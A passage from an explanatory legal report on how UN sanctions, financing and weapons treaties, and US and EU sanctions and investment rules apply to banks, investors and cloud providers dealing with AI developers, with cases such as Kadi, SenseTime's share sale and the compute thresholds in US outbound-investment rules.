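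The main legal risk comes from US sanctions. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's weekly survey, reports that on 23 November the US Treasury sanctioned 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators that it accused of running Iran's shadow banking network. The Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in transactions possibly linked to the network, some of which went from banks in mainland China, Singapore and the United Kingdom to banks in the United Arab Emirates. Steptoe expects greater risks for companies based in Dubai, Hong Kong and Turkey. These US measures would threaten those companies even if Russia and China were right about the UN sanctions.

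The UN measures cover Iran's nuclear and missile work and the people on the sanctions lists. They do not apply to an Iranian company that builds a chatbot unless someone on a list owns or controls the company, or its work could contribute to the banned programmes.

### Can the Council bind a bank directly?

In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ considered a question close to whether the Council could skip the domestic step and order the bank in T to stop. Resolution 1244 (1999) had placed Kosovo under UN administration, and in 2008 the leaders of its Albanian majority declared independence from Serbia. The Court considered whether they had violated the resolution. It noted that the Council quite often makes demands on actors other than states and international organisations, and held that one must establish case by case whom the Council intended to bind. The resolution made demands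 on Kosovo's armed Albanian groups, but the Court found no sign that the Council meant to stop the leaders from declaring independence, and so concluded that they had not violated it.

The opinion supports the view that the Council can create duties for private persons if it clearly intends to. The tribunals it set up for Yugoslavia and Rwanda also support this view because they tried individuals, though mostly for acts that were already crimes under international law. However, Articles 25 and 48 mention only members, and a commercial bank is very different from a rebel army that the Council wants to disarm, because the bank's home government can simply pass a law to bind it.

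The Security Council seems to prefer to act through states even when it wants to influence companies. In 2010, for example, it called upon states to urge importers of Congolese minerals to check that they were not funding armed groups. Even if a resolution ordered named banks to stop lending, it would take a domestic court to fine them. A judge in a country such as the United Kingdom would not do that based on a resolution alone.

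### Listed persons in court

Domestic and EU courts can also undo a listing's effect, as the *Ahmed* case showed in Britain and the litigation over Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, showed in the EU. A UN committee listed Kadi in October 2001 as an associate of al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. Nobody gave him the evidence. In 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could review the freeze only against the most basic norms of international law, because the EU was carrying out a binding resolution.

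In 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the resolution behind it, and that the regulation had to respect fundamental rights. It annulled the freeze on Kadi and on Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation linked to a money-transfer network, because neither had received the reasons for the listing or a fair chance to answer them. Unlike the UK Supreme Court in *Ahmed*, it left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again. In 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time, holding that at least one reason must be sufficiently specific and rest on solid facts. By then the UN had removed him from its list. The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson, who examines requests for removal from the al-Qaida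 list but not from the lists for North Korea or Iran.

An AI developer on the Council's sanctions list could use the same argument if it had assets in Europe. The evidence against it might be intelligence about who uses its models, which governments are reluctant to show to judges. If the developer won, European banks and cloud companies could deal with it again, although the Council would still require member states to freeze its assets. With a three-month delay like the one the Court allowed, banks would not have to release the money immediately.

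### What counts as funds

Financing treaties are a second way to reach private firms, and a state can join them whatever the Council does. The main one is the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which only four states had ratified by September 2001. The Council then copied its central offence into resolution 1373, which bound the states that had not ratified the convention and called on them to join it.

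Under Article 2 of the Terrorist Financing Convention, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting funds, "by any means, directly or indirectly", with the intention or knowledge that they will be used for terrorist acts. The offence is complete even if the money is never used. Article 5 requires each state to make companies liable when a person responsible for managing or controlling them commits the offence in that capacity. The penalty may be criminal, civil or administrative. Under Article 18, states must cooperate in preventing the offence, including by requiring financial institutions to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. These duties fall on states, but states can meet several of them only by legislating for banks.

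Article 1 of the Terrorist Financing Convention defines funds as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible", with examples such as bank credits, shares and letters of credit. Ukraine relied on this broad definition when it sued Russia at the ICJ in 2017. It argued that funds include weapons, and that Russia had failed to prevent people from supplying armed groups in eastern Ukraine with training and weapons, including the missile system that shot down Flight MH17.

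The Court disagreed in its judgment of 31 January 2024. It read "funds" as resources provided for their monetary and financial value, which excludes the means used to commit terrorist acts, such as weapons and training camps. It relied on the financial character of the examples in Article 1, on other articles on matters such as bank secrecy, and on the purpose of the treaty, which targets financing and not support for terrorism in general. It accepted that funds can include gold, artwork, oil or cryptocurrency as well as cash. The Court rejected most of Ukraine's claims under the convention but found that Russia had breached Article 9 by not investigating people whom Ukraine had accused of financing terrorism.

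The judgment does not mention computing, so its effect on rented chips has to be inferred. Suppose a terrorist group rents a thousand hours on a cluster in U to train a model that plans attacks. The group wants the hours for what the chips can do, as it would want a training camp, so the hours are probably not funds. A bank loan to pay for them clearly is. An outside donor who pays the group's cloud bill has probably provided funds indirectly, even though the group never receives the money. Cloud credits that the group could resell look more like oil or cryptocurrency. A cloud company that knowingly let the group run up a large unpaid bill would be extending credit, and a prosecutor could argue that the credit counts as funds even if the computing does not.

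A financing treaty for AI that covers "assets of every kind" would probably not reach a cloud company. Resolution 1373 is somewhat wider because it adds economic resources and "financial or other related services", but "related" most naturally means related to finance. The Security Council's definition for North Korea is more likely to cover cloud services. Resolution 2270 (2016) defines economic resources as assets, including intangible ones, that could be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Rented chips fit that description fairly well if the developer can sell access to the model it trains on them, and less well if it trains the model for its own use.

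The 1999 convention cannot be used against ordinary AI developers, whose work has nothing to do with terrorism. The Court held in 2019 that the convention does not address a state's own financing of terrorism, although states must still act against individuals, including officials, who commit the offence.

### Standards that are not a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force has probably done more than any treaty to make banks apply these sanctions, although its recommendations do not legally bind even its members. The G7 set it up in 1989, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, either as members or through regional bodies like the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force. Recommendation 7 calls for freezing the assets of people on the UN's North Korea and Iran lists "without delay", which the Task Force interprets as ideally within hours of the listing.

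The pressure to comply comes from inspections, in which assessors from other countries examine a country's laws, then interview its regulators and banks to see whether the rules work in practice. A country that does badly may be put under increased monitoring on the Task Force's "grey list", and foreign banks then tend to ask more questions about payments from there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The estimate depends on how well the statistical controls account for other problems that scare investors, which listed countries often have. Still, the prospect of such a loss gives a finance ministry a strong reason to get the required laws passed and fine banks that break them.

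Since 2020 the Task Force has also asked countries and financial firms to assess the risk that they might break these sanctions or help someone evade them. In a country that takes this seriously, a bank checks who owns its customers and may ask a trading company why it needs so many chips. Cloud companies face less pressure. The freeze in Recommendation 7 applies to them as it does to everyone else, but they fall outside the rules on checking customers and reporting suspicions, which cover banks, casinos, lawyers, gold dealers and similar businesses. Task Force assessors would therefore not normally ask a data centre who is training models on its servers.

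The Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 7 relies on the Security Council's sanctions lists, so it does not require banks to freeze an AI developer's assets unless the Council lists that developer. The Task Force could write a new standard on AI without a treaty, but it decides by consensus, and both China and the United States are members.

### Duties without a Council decision

A duty to prevent private dealings can sometimes arise without a Security Council vote. In 1971 the ICJ advised that states must not enter into economic dealings with South Africa concerning Namibia that might entrench its unlawful presence there. This mainly concerned states' own conduct. In its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, the Court found Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. It repeated the 1971 wording and added that states must "take steps to prevent trade or investment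 relations" that help maintain the illegal situation there.

Most trade and investment is private, so this added duty can hardly apply only to governments' own purchases. The Court did not say what steps suffice, but its opinion leaves room for a state to ban imports of goods from Israeli settlements or forbid its banks to finance building there. The advisory opinion is not binding, although the Court was describing obligations that it considers states to have already. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, also non-binding, that called on states to take steps to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction do not assist in maintaining the situation.

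The duty follows from a few fundamental rules, such as the right of peoples to self-determination and the ban on acquiring territory by force. Building a powerful model does not break any of these rules. If S occupied part of a neighbouring country and its developers ran the occupation's surveillance system from a data centre there, the reasoning might require T to stop its bank from financing the data centre. The reasoning would be much harder to apply to the same developers' work at home.

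### The veto

The American and Chinese vetoes make Council sanctions unlikely against the developers that governments worry about most. A non-procedural decision also needs nine votes, though in practice a permanent member's abstention does not block it. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so both countries could veto sanctions on their own developers. Russia, Britain and France can also use their vetoes to protect an ally, as the Iran vetoes show.

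Sanctions committees usually add names by consensus among all fifteen Security Council members, so even an elected member, which has no veto in the Council, can keep a company off an existing list. A state that could not get a Council decision might go to the General Assembly, where there is no veto, but the Assembly can only recommend economic sanctions.

A permanent member might agree in advance to rules that could later hurt its own AI developers, since Russia and China accepted a clause that would restore sanctions on Iran without a further vote. But that clause limited their power to protect another country, and a government would be much more reluctant to give up the power to protect its own companies. The dispute over the Iran clause since September 2025 suggests that a permanent member might also reject the result when such rules took effect. Council sanctions are more plausible against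 a developer in a state without a veto or a protector on the Council, but that developer would probably rent computing power from companies whose home governments can already forbid the service without the Council.

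## Do weapons treaties forbid private finance and services?

Permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot veto a weapons treaty that other states want to sign, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. Its effect on a private bank depends mostly on two clauses. An assistance clause forbids the state to help others with the banned activity. An implementation clause requires the state to stop private parties from doing what the treaty prohibits. The main weapons treaties word and combine these clauses differently, and none expressly bans loans or investments.

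### From supplying states to private persons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals mostly with what governments supply. Under Article I, the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or in any way help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. Under Article III.2, no party may provide a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially made to process it, unless international safeguards apply to the material. Neither article mentions companies. Exporting governments accept that "provide" includes sales by their firms, and since the 1970s groups of them have agreed on lists of items that need an export licence. The lists cover equipment, materials and technology, so they don't require a licence for a bank loan.

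This did little to stop private suppliers from helping A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. In 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts, but said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia was a party to the treaty, but its police cleared the company of wrongdoing. Malaysia did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2010, six years after resolution 1540 required every state to have such controls.

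The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has both clauses. Article III forbids a party to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" in making biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of such weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. It does not mention assistance. T would therefore have to shut down a weapons laboratory at home, but Article IV does not clearly oblige it to forbid a bank in T from lending to such a laboratory in S. Article IV does not require criminal penalties either. The United States joined in 1975 but made private work on biological weapons a specific federal crime only in 1990. Its statute went further than Article IV by also punishing anyone who knowingly assists a foreign state or organisation in such work.

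The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed this gap. Article I.1(d) forbids a party to assist "anyone", in any way, in an activity that the convention prohibits to its parties. Article VII.1(a) requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the convention prohibits to a state, and to pass criminal laws for this. Assistance is one of the prohibited activities, so each party must make private assistance a crime too. A banker in T who knowingly financed a nerve-agent plant in S would probably be committing a crime under the laws that the convention requires T to pass.

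Article VII.1(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons". If the bank made the loan through a branch in U, T would have to be able to prosecute a banker who was its national. T could also prosecute the bank for what the branch did, but the convention would not require it to. If U had joined the convention, as nearly every state has, U would have to act against the branch. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, reports that a large minority of parties still lack laws covering every required measure.

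An assistance clause also avoids the limit that the International Court of Justice put on financing treaties when it read "funds" to mean only things valued for their monetary worth. A cloud company that knowingly rented out chips for designing a nerve agent would be assisting, whether or not computing time counts as funds. Proving that it knew would be hard, because cloud companies usually do not see what their customers compute.

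### Does "assist" include investing?

The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) contain nearly the same two clauses. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives, some of which fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. Article 1(1)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to engage in prohibited activity, including production. Article 9 requires each party to use all appropriate legal measures, including criminal penalties, to prevent and suppress prohibited activity by persons under its jurisdiction. Governments disagree about whether a bank or pension fund that invests in a producer is assisting production.

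The case for a ban starts from the words "assist" and "anyone", which the clause does not limit to particular kinds of help or recipient. A factory needs capital, so financing one assists production in the ordinary sense of the word. The producer need not be breaking any law, because the clause covers activity prohibited "to a State Party". An American company could lawfully make cluster munitions in the United States, which has not joined the treaty, but a Norwegian bank that financed the production line would still be assisting a prohibited activity.

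Those who read the clause narrowly point out that states know how to ban financing when they want to, as they did nine years earlier in the Terrorist Financing Convention. Resolution 1540 also lists financing separately from assistance. The causal link between finance and weapons can be hard to establish too. An investor who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, and a general loan to a conglomerate may pay for fireworks or trucks. Criminal law in most countries would require the helper to know about the crime and contribute to it in some real way.

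The objection about cause is strong for share purchases but weak for a loan for a cluster-munitions plant. The British government took roughly this view in December 2009, when a minister told Parliament that its bill would ban direct funding of production but not indirect financing. More than thirty other governments have said they regard investment in production as prohibited assistance, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor, a yearly survey by campaign groups. It lists Germany, Japan and Sweden among the few that have taken the opposite view. Under the law of treaties, the parties' later practice can settle what a clause means if it shows that they agree, which is hard to claim when three significant parties dissent.

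By the Monitor's count, eleven parties have settled the question for their own investors by passing laws that expressly ban investment. These laws differ considerably.

| Country | What the law forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (2007) | Financing producers, directly or indirectly, including through shares and bonds | Index funds; separate projects unrelated to the weapons |
| Ireland (2008) | Investing public money in producers | Private money, apart from the general ban on assistance |
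| Luxembourg (2009) | Knowingly financing cluster munitions | Money given without that knowledge |
| New Zealand (2009) | Investing with the intention or knowledge that the funds will go into development or production | General investment in a company that also makes other things |
| Netherlands (2013) | Loans to producers and purchases of their securities by financial firms | Index funds where producers make up less than 5 per cent |
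| Switzerland (2013) | Direct financing of banned weapons, and indirect financing meant to get around that ban | Ordinary share purchases without that aim |

Belgium legislated a year before states adopted the convention, so the treaty cannot have been the legal basis for its ban. Its law also required the government to publish a list of companies to avoid. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, reported in 2018 that the government still had not done so, so each bank had to identify the producers itself. New Zealand's law is the closest of these laws to ordinary criminal law, and a prosecutor would struggle to use it against a fund that bought shares in a large defence group.

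These laws bind investors where the treaty alone probably would not. In Germany, Japan and Sweden, institutions could decide for themselves whether to make comparable investments under the same treaty text. PAX's 2017 report named four Japanese financial groups, including Mitsubishi UFJ, among the investors in cluster-munition producers.

### The same words for nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, repeats the cluster-munitions treaty's ban on assisting anyone and adds the words "in any way". Its Article 5 repeats the duty to prevent and suppress private conduct. During the negotiations in 2017, several delegations wanted an explicit ban on financing. Others thought that "assist" already covered it, and the conference adopted a text that does not mention financing. Opponents of reading "assist" broadly can treat the omission as a refusal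 to ban financing, while supporters can say an explicit ban was unnecessary. Because the record fits both accounts, the question has to be decided from the treaty's text. The arguments are much the same as for cluster munitions, though "in any way" helps the broad reading a little.

The dispute has little legal effect for most large lenders, because none of the nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither have Germany, Japan or Switzerland. Swiss law still bans direct financing of nuclear weapons, under 2013 rules that also cover biological and chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions.

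### Did the rules move money?

PAX published regular counts of investors in cluster-munition producers until 2018. Its researchers listed companies, then searched financial databases, company reports and stock-exchange filings for loans, help in issuing shares and bonds, and holdings above a small threshold. In 2017 they found 166 institutions with about $31 billion invested in six producers. In 2018 they found 88 institutions with about $9 billion in seven.

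Much of this apparent collapse in investment came from changes in the list of companies. PAX removed two large American firms: Textron, which had announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, and Orbital ATK, which Northrop Grumman had bought. A fund that held Textron shares throughout would have disappeared from the count without selling anything. Textron told its shareholders that the political environment had made it hard to get government approval for foreign sales, and did not cite a shortage of capital.

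Most of the investors PAX found were from the United States, China and South Korea, which have not joined the convention. This is consistent with the convention deterring European investment. However, investors everywhere tend to invest in companies in their own country, and most of the listed producers were American, Chinese or South Korean, so the pattern might have been similar without the convention.

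Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sells solar panels in Europe, is better evidence that exclusion can affect a company. European investors had excluded it for years because it made cluster munitions. In 2020 it moved that business into a separate company, which it then sold. Exclusion probably contributed to the decision, but the new owner, which European investors were unlikely to finance anyway, continued production.

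The nuclear counts come from PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which use similar methods. Their early 2024 report found 287 institutions with substantial financial ties to 24 companies involved in making nuclear weapons, and their early 2025 report found 260. Between the two reports, the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held in the companies rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. Defence shares were rising, so the total could increase without any new investment. Loans and help with issuing securities, a better measure of money reaching the companies, fell from about $343 billion to about $270 billion. But each report covers deals over more than two years and the two periods overlap, so part of the fall may reflect old loans dropping out of the count.

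The nuclear totals also overstate the money that goes to weapons. Boeing both maintains nuclear missiles and sells airliners, and the researchers count a general loan to it in full because they cannot tell what it paid for. They can also see little of the government funding. This gap matters most for Russia and China, where state companies do the work.

In 2022, PAX and ICAN also found 101 institutions with a public policy against investing in nuclear-weapon producers. They judged 59 of these policies comprehensive, meaning they found no exceptions for particular producers, weapons or kinds of finance. The rest had gaps, such as not covering funds that the institution manages for clients. The total is a poor measure of how much money has moved, because a small ethical bank and a large pension fund each count once.

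ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in nuclear-weapon producers. It cited the new treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had refused to join and no Dutch law required the sale. Norway's state fund had excluded such companies more than a decade earlier, before the treaty existed. A weapons treaty can thus give investors a reason to sell even where it does not bind their government, though some investors exclude weapon producers without one.

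### The autonomous-weapons text

The treaty talks most closely related to AI are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. These talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols for particular weapons. Those protocols are a poor starting point for regulating lenders. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their transfer to any state or non-state entity, and the protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires parties to prevent and suppress breaches by private persons, but neither has a general ban on assistance like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

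A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) provides that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. A separate paragraph would require states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law by persons under their jurisdiction.

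Together these two paragraphs would have done less than their equivalents in the cluster-munitions treaty, which requires governments to stop private people from doing anything it forbids states to do. The draft covered only violations of international law, and a private company that builds a banned weapon, or a bank that lends to it, does not necessarily violate international law. The draft did not mention assistance or finance.

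The chair then seems to have dropped the manufacturing paragraph. According to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates on 3 September 2026 that he had removed a paragraph because some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Armenia was sorry that the revised text did not address transfers. The chair suggested that the deleted material might return in later negotiations.

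The group adopted its report on 4 September. Russia, the United States and others had weakened the final text, which no longer referred to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair's summary of the report to a preparatory committee, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covered definition, human control, risk reduction and accountability but did not mention assistance or finance. Turkey stated that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

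The report's definition could still matter to cloud companies. It covers a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can find, select and engage a target without human intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, and argues that the new wording might include parts of a network that only feed data into targeting, even if they are not weapons themselves. On that reading, a target-recognition model running in a commercial data centre might be part of a weapon system. He says states may then have to review such components for legality before using them. The company that hosts the model would have no new duty unless a later instrument added one.

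The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once, and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed such negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed and the proposal failed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could also block a clause on private lenders.

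Some investors are following the talks anyway. On 2 September, while experts were still debating the text, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots held a side event on autonomous weapons "in conversation with investors", according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. For now, an investor that wants to avoid makers of autonomous weapons has no treaty list or agreed ban to rely on, so it would have to write its own definition.

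## What may a bank or investor not do with a listed developer?

Whether a bank may lend to a listed developer depends on which list the developer is on. SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, is on two American lists, and neither by itself prohibits an American bank from lending to it.

### A full asset freeze

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the American president freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the freezes and publishes a list of the people and companies they cover.

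The freezes bind American citizens and residents, anyone in the United States, and American companies including their foreign branches. Anyone bound by them must block any property of a listed person that they hold and report it to OFAC within ten business days. Without a licence, they may not lend to a listed company, buy its shares or process its payments. Investors who already own shares cannot sell them either, though OFAC often issues a temporary licence to let them sell.

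In April 2022 OFAC froze the assets of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which a year later released a language model called GigaChat. The freeze also covers Sberbank's subsidiaries under the "50 percent rule", which freezes any company that listed persons own by half or more, even if the company is not listed itself. OFAC adds up the stakes of different listed persons, so holdings of 30 and 25 per cent together trigger the rule. It also tests each step of an ownership chain separately. If a listed person owns half of company X, and X owns half of company Y, the freeze covers Y too, although the listed person's indirect share of Y is only a quarter. The rule depends on ownership, not control, so it doesn't cover a start-up that a listed person runs with a 40 per cent stake.

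Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a firm that did not know it was dealing with a listed person. The maximum fine in 2025 was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A prison sentence, of up to 20 years, requires a wilful breach. In 2019 Apple settled for about $467,000 under a similar American statute on drug traffickers because it had kept paying a listed Slovenian app developer. Its software had missed the developer because the list had the company's legal suffix in lower case with full stops and Apple's records had it in capitals without them.

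Strict liability and the 50 percent rule give an American bank a strong reason to trace a start-up's owners before it lends. Under the EU's Ukraine-related rules, by contrast, a bank is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. But European authorities consider who controls a company as well as who owns it, so the start-up with the 40 percent owner could have its assets frozen in Frankfurt but not in New York.

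### Shares but not loans

The United States has a much narrower tool for Chinese companies that it links to the military or surveillance. Under an order that President Trump signed in November 2020 and President Biden rewrote in June 2021, Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The ban also covers derivatives and funds that give exposure to those securities. It starts 60 days after a company is added to the list, and Americans have a year from that addition to sell what they hold. Anyone who still holds shares after that may keep them but needs a licence to sell them.

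An American bank may lend a company on this list $100 million but may not buy $100 million of its traded bonds, because traded bonds are securities and bank loans generally are not. The bank may also hold the company's deposits and move its payments. The 50 percent rule does not apply, so the ban covers only companies the Treasury names.

Xiaomi, a phone maker that now also builds AI models, got off an earlier version of the list by suing. The Pentagon chose the companies for that version, and its case against Xiaomi rested largely on a state award to the founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A federal judge in Washington found this evidence insufficient and suspended the ban in March 2021, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi two months later. Biden's order later gave the Treasury the power to choose the companies.

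### SenseTime's share sale

SenseTime is the best test of how a securities ban affects an AI developer's funding. In December 2021 it was about to sell 1.5 billion shares in Hong Kong at between HK$3.85 and HK$3.99 each, to raise up to $767 million. On 10 December, the day it was due to set the price, the Treasury put it on the list for developing facial recognition that could identify ethnic Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusation, and on 13 December it postponed the sale.

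On 20 December SenseTime relaunched the sale with the same number of shares and price range, but excluded American buyers. Large investors who had committed in advance, several of them Chinese state-backed funds, raised their commitments from about $450 million to $512 million, two thirds of the total raised. The company sold the shares at the bottom of the range, raised about HK$5.78 billion ($740 million), and began trading on 30 December. HSBC, a British bank, was one of the three sponsors of the listing.

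SenseTime raised HK$210 million, or 3.5 per cent, less than it would have at the top of the price range, and the sale was delayed by less than two weeks. Even that small loss may have had other causes, since many Chinese technology shares were falling that month. But the press had reported earlier in the year that the sale could raise up to $2 billion. SenseTime had cut its plans before the sanctions listing, perhaps partly because investors already feared it would be listed.

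SenseTime excluded Americans from its share sale in December 2021, citing the changing nature of the American rules, although the law did not strictly require it to. The ban on its securities would start only on 8 February 2022. The company also pointed out that the Treasury had named a subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, while the seller was the parent, SenseTime Group Inc. Any Americans who bought the shares might soon have had to sell them.

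### Goods, and the money that pays for them

SenseTime had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since October 2019, but the listing did not block its share sale because the list controls goods. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, was added to the list in January 2025 and raised about $560 million in a Hong Kong share sale a year later.

The export rules restrict some loans through a clause called General Prohibition Ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, part of the Commerce Department's export regulations, forbids anyone to "finance" or otherwise service an item covered by the rules, knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The clause also contains the word "loan", but in a list of verbs (sell, store, loan, dispose of) where it most naturally means lending the item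 itself. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule on penalties also covers negotiations to arrange such deals, so a banker could be in breach before paying out any money.

A bank breaks the rule if it lends a listed developer money to buy Nvidia chips, knowing that the developer has no export licence. A loan for salaries finances no controlled item, although it may free other money for chips. The clause also covers past violations, so a bank breaks the rule if it refinances a data centre knowing that its chips left the United States illegally. If the bank took those chips as security and sold them after a default, it would probably break the rule again.

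In guidance to financial institutions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) stated that the clause applies to them wherever they are located or headquartered. The law firm Paul, Weiss thought this was the first time the bureau had formally indicated that it could act directly against banks, American or foreign. The bureau also wants banks to give heavy weight to a customer's presence on one of its lists when they judge the risk of a violation.

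The bank's liability then depends on what it knows. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which investigators may infer from a bank's wilful avoidance of the facts. The bureau accepts that banks cannot check every payment for violations before it goes through. It recommends checking customers against its lists when they open an account and at intervals afterwards, then reviewing past payments for warning signs, such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods or an address shared with a company on the Entity List. A bank that cannot explain such a sign should refuse further business with the parties involved, or risk liability for the next payment.

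For some cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, the bureau recommends that banks check the parties' names before the money moves. The names to look for include people who have lost their export privileges, military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and certain companies on the Entity List, among them many Chinese firms in advanced computing. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it can establish that the export is lawful. The bureau does not confirm licences to third parties, so the bank has to get a copy of the licence from its customer.

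A bank can also gain knowledge of a violation from the bureau, which may notify the bank after it reports suspicious activity to the Treasury. The bureau then expects the bank to stop financing the goods and, if necessary, to drop the customer.

General Prohibition Seven also bars Americans from knowingly supporting military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries by performing any contract or service, including financing, even where no American item is involved. A New York bank could therefore lend an ordinary listed developer money for salaries, but not for a model that the bank knows China's military intelligence will use.

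### Europe's loan bans

The EU has restricted lending and capital raising, a measure narrower than a full freeze but broader than a ban on trading a company's securities. In the summer of 2014 it forbade anyone bound by its rules to deal in new shares or longer-term debt of five Russian state banks, including Sberbank. In September it also banned new loans of more than 30 days and extended the restrictions to some defence and oil companies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it removed the exemption for loans of 30 days or less.

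A European bank could still hold the borrower's deposits and process its payments. The ban allowed loans to finance lawful trade between the EU and other countries, as long as the bank documented the purpose. It also covered companies outside the EU that were more than half owned by a listed borrower, but not the borrower's subsidiaries inside the EU. Sberbank's subsidiary in Vienna, a European bank with European depositors, could therefore go on borrowing.

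These bans would stop a Frankfurt bank from buying Sberbank's new bonds, but they do not cover a private Chinese developer. By January 2025, the EU's only step on Chinese AI was to recommend that member states review deals their investors had made since 2021 in chips, AI and quantum technology.

### Investment rules that need no list

Since 2 January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that develop certain chips, quantum technologies or AI systems. The Treasury administers the rules, which are in Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. There is no list of the companies covered, so investors have to make reasonable enquiries about whether a company is covered.

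The covered transactions are those that tend to bring influence and expertise as well as money:

- buying shares, or rights that can convert into shares;
- entering a joint venture;
- building or buying operations that will do the restricted work;
- putting money into a foreign fund that will probably invest in such companies.

A loan is a covered transaction only if it gives the lender something typical of an owner, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint a director, so an ordinary loan with interest and a repayment date is not covered. If the borrower defaults and the bank takes shares instead, that may be a covered transaction, with an exception for banks that hold a passive part of a syndicated loan. Publicly traded shares are exempt, so an American fund that may not buy SenseTime's shares because the company is on the Treasury's list could buy shares in a rival that trades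 on the same exchange but is not on the list.

For AI, the rules prohibit an investment if the company develops a system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if it trains mainly on biological sequence data. They also prohibit it, regardless of the computation used, if the system is intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Otherwise, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal if the system was trained with more than 10²³ operations or is intended for certain uses, such as hacking or controlling robots.

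DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 probably fell between the two thresholds. The Chinese developer reported that the model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per parameter used, per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold for a ban and 33 times the threshold for notification. If V3 were the only consideration, an American venture fund could have bought a stake in the company, as long as it told the Treasury and the model was not meant for a prohibited use. Developers now train larger models, and many publish less about them, so an investor may struggle to estimate the figure.

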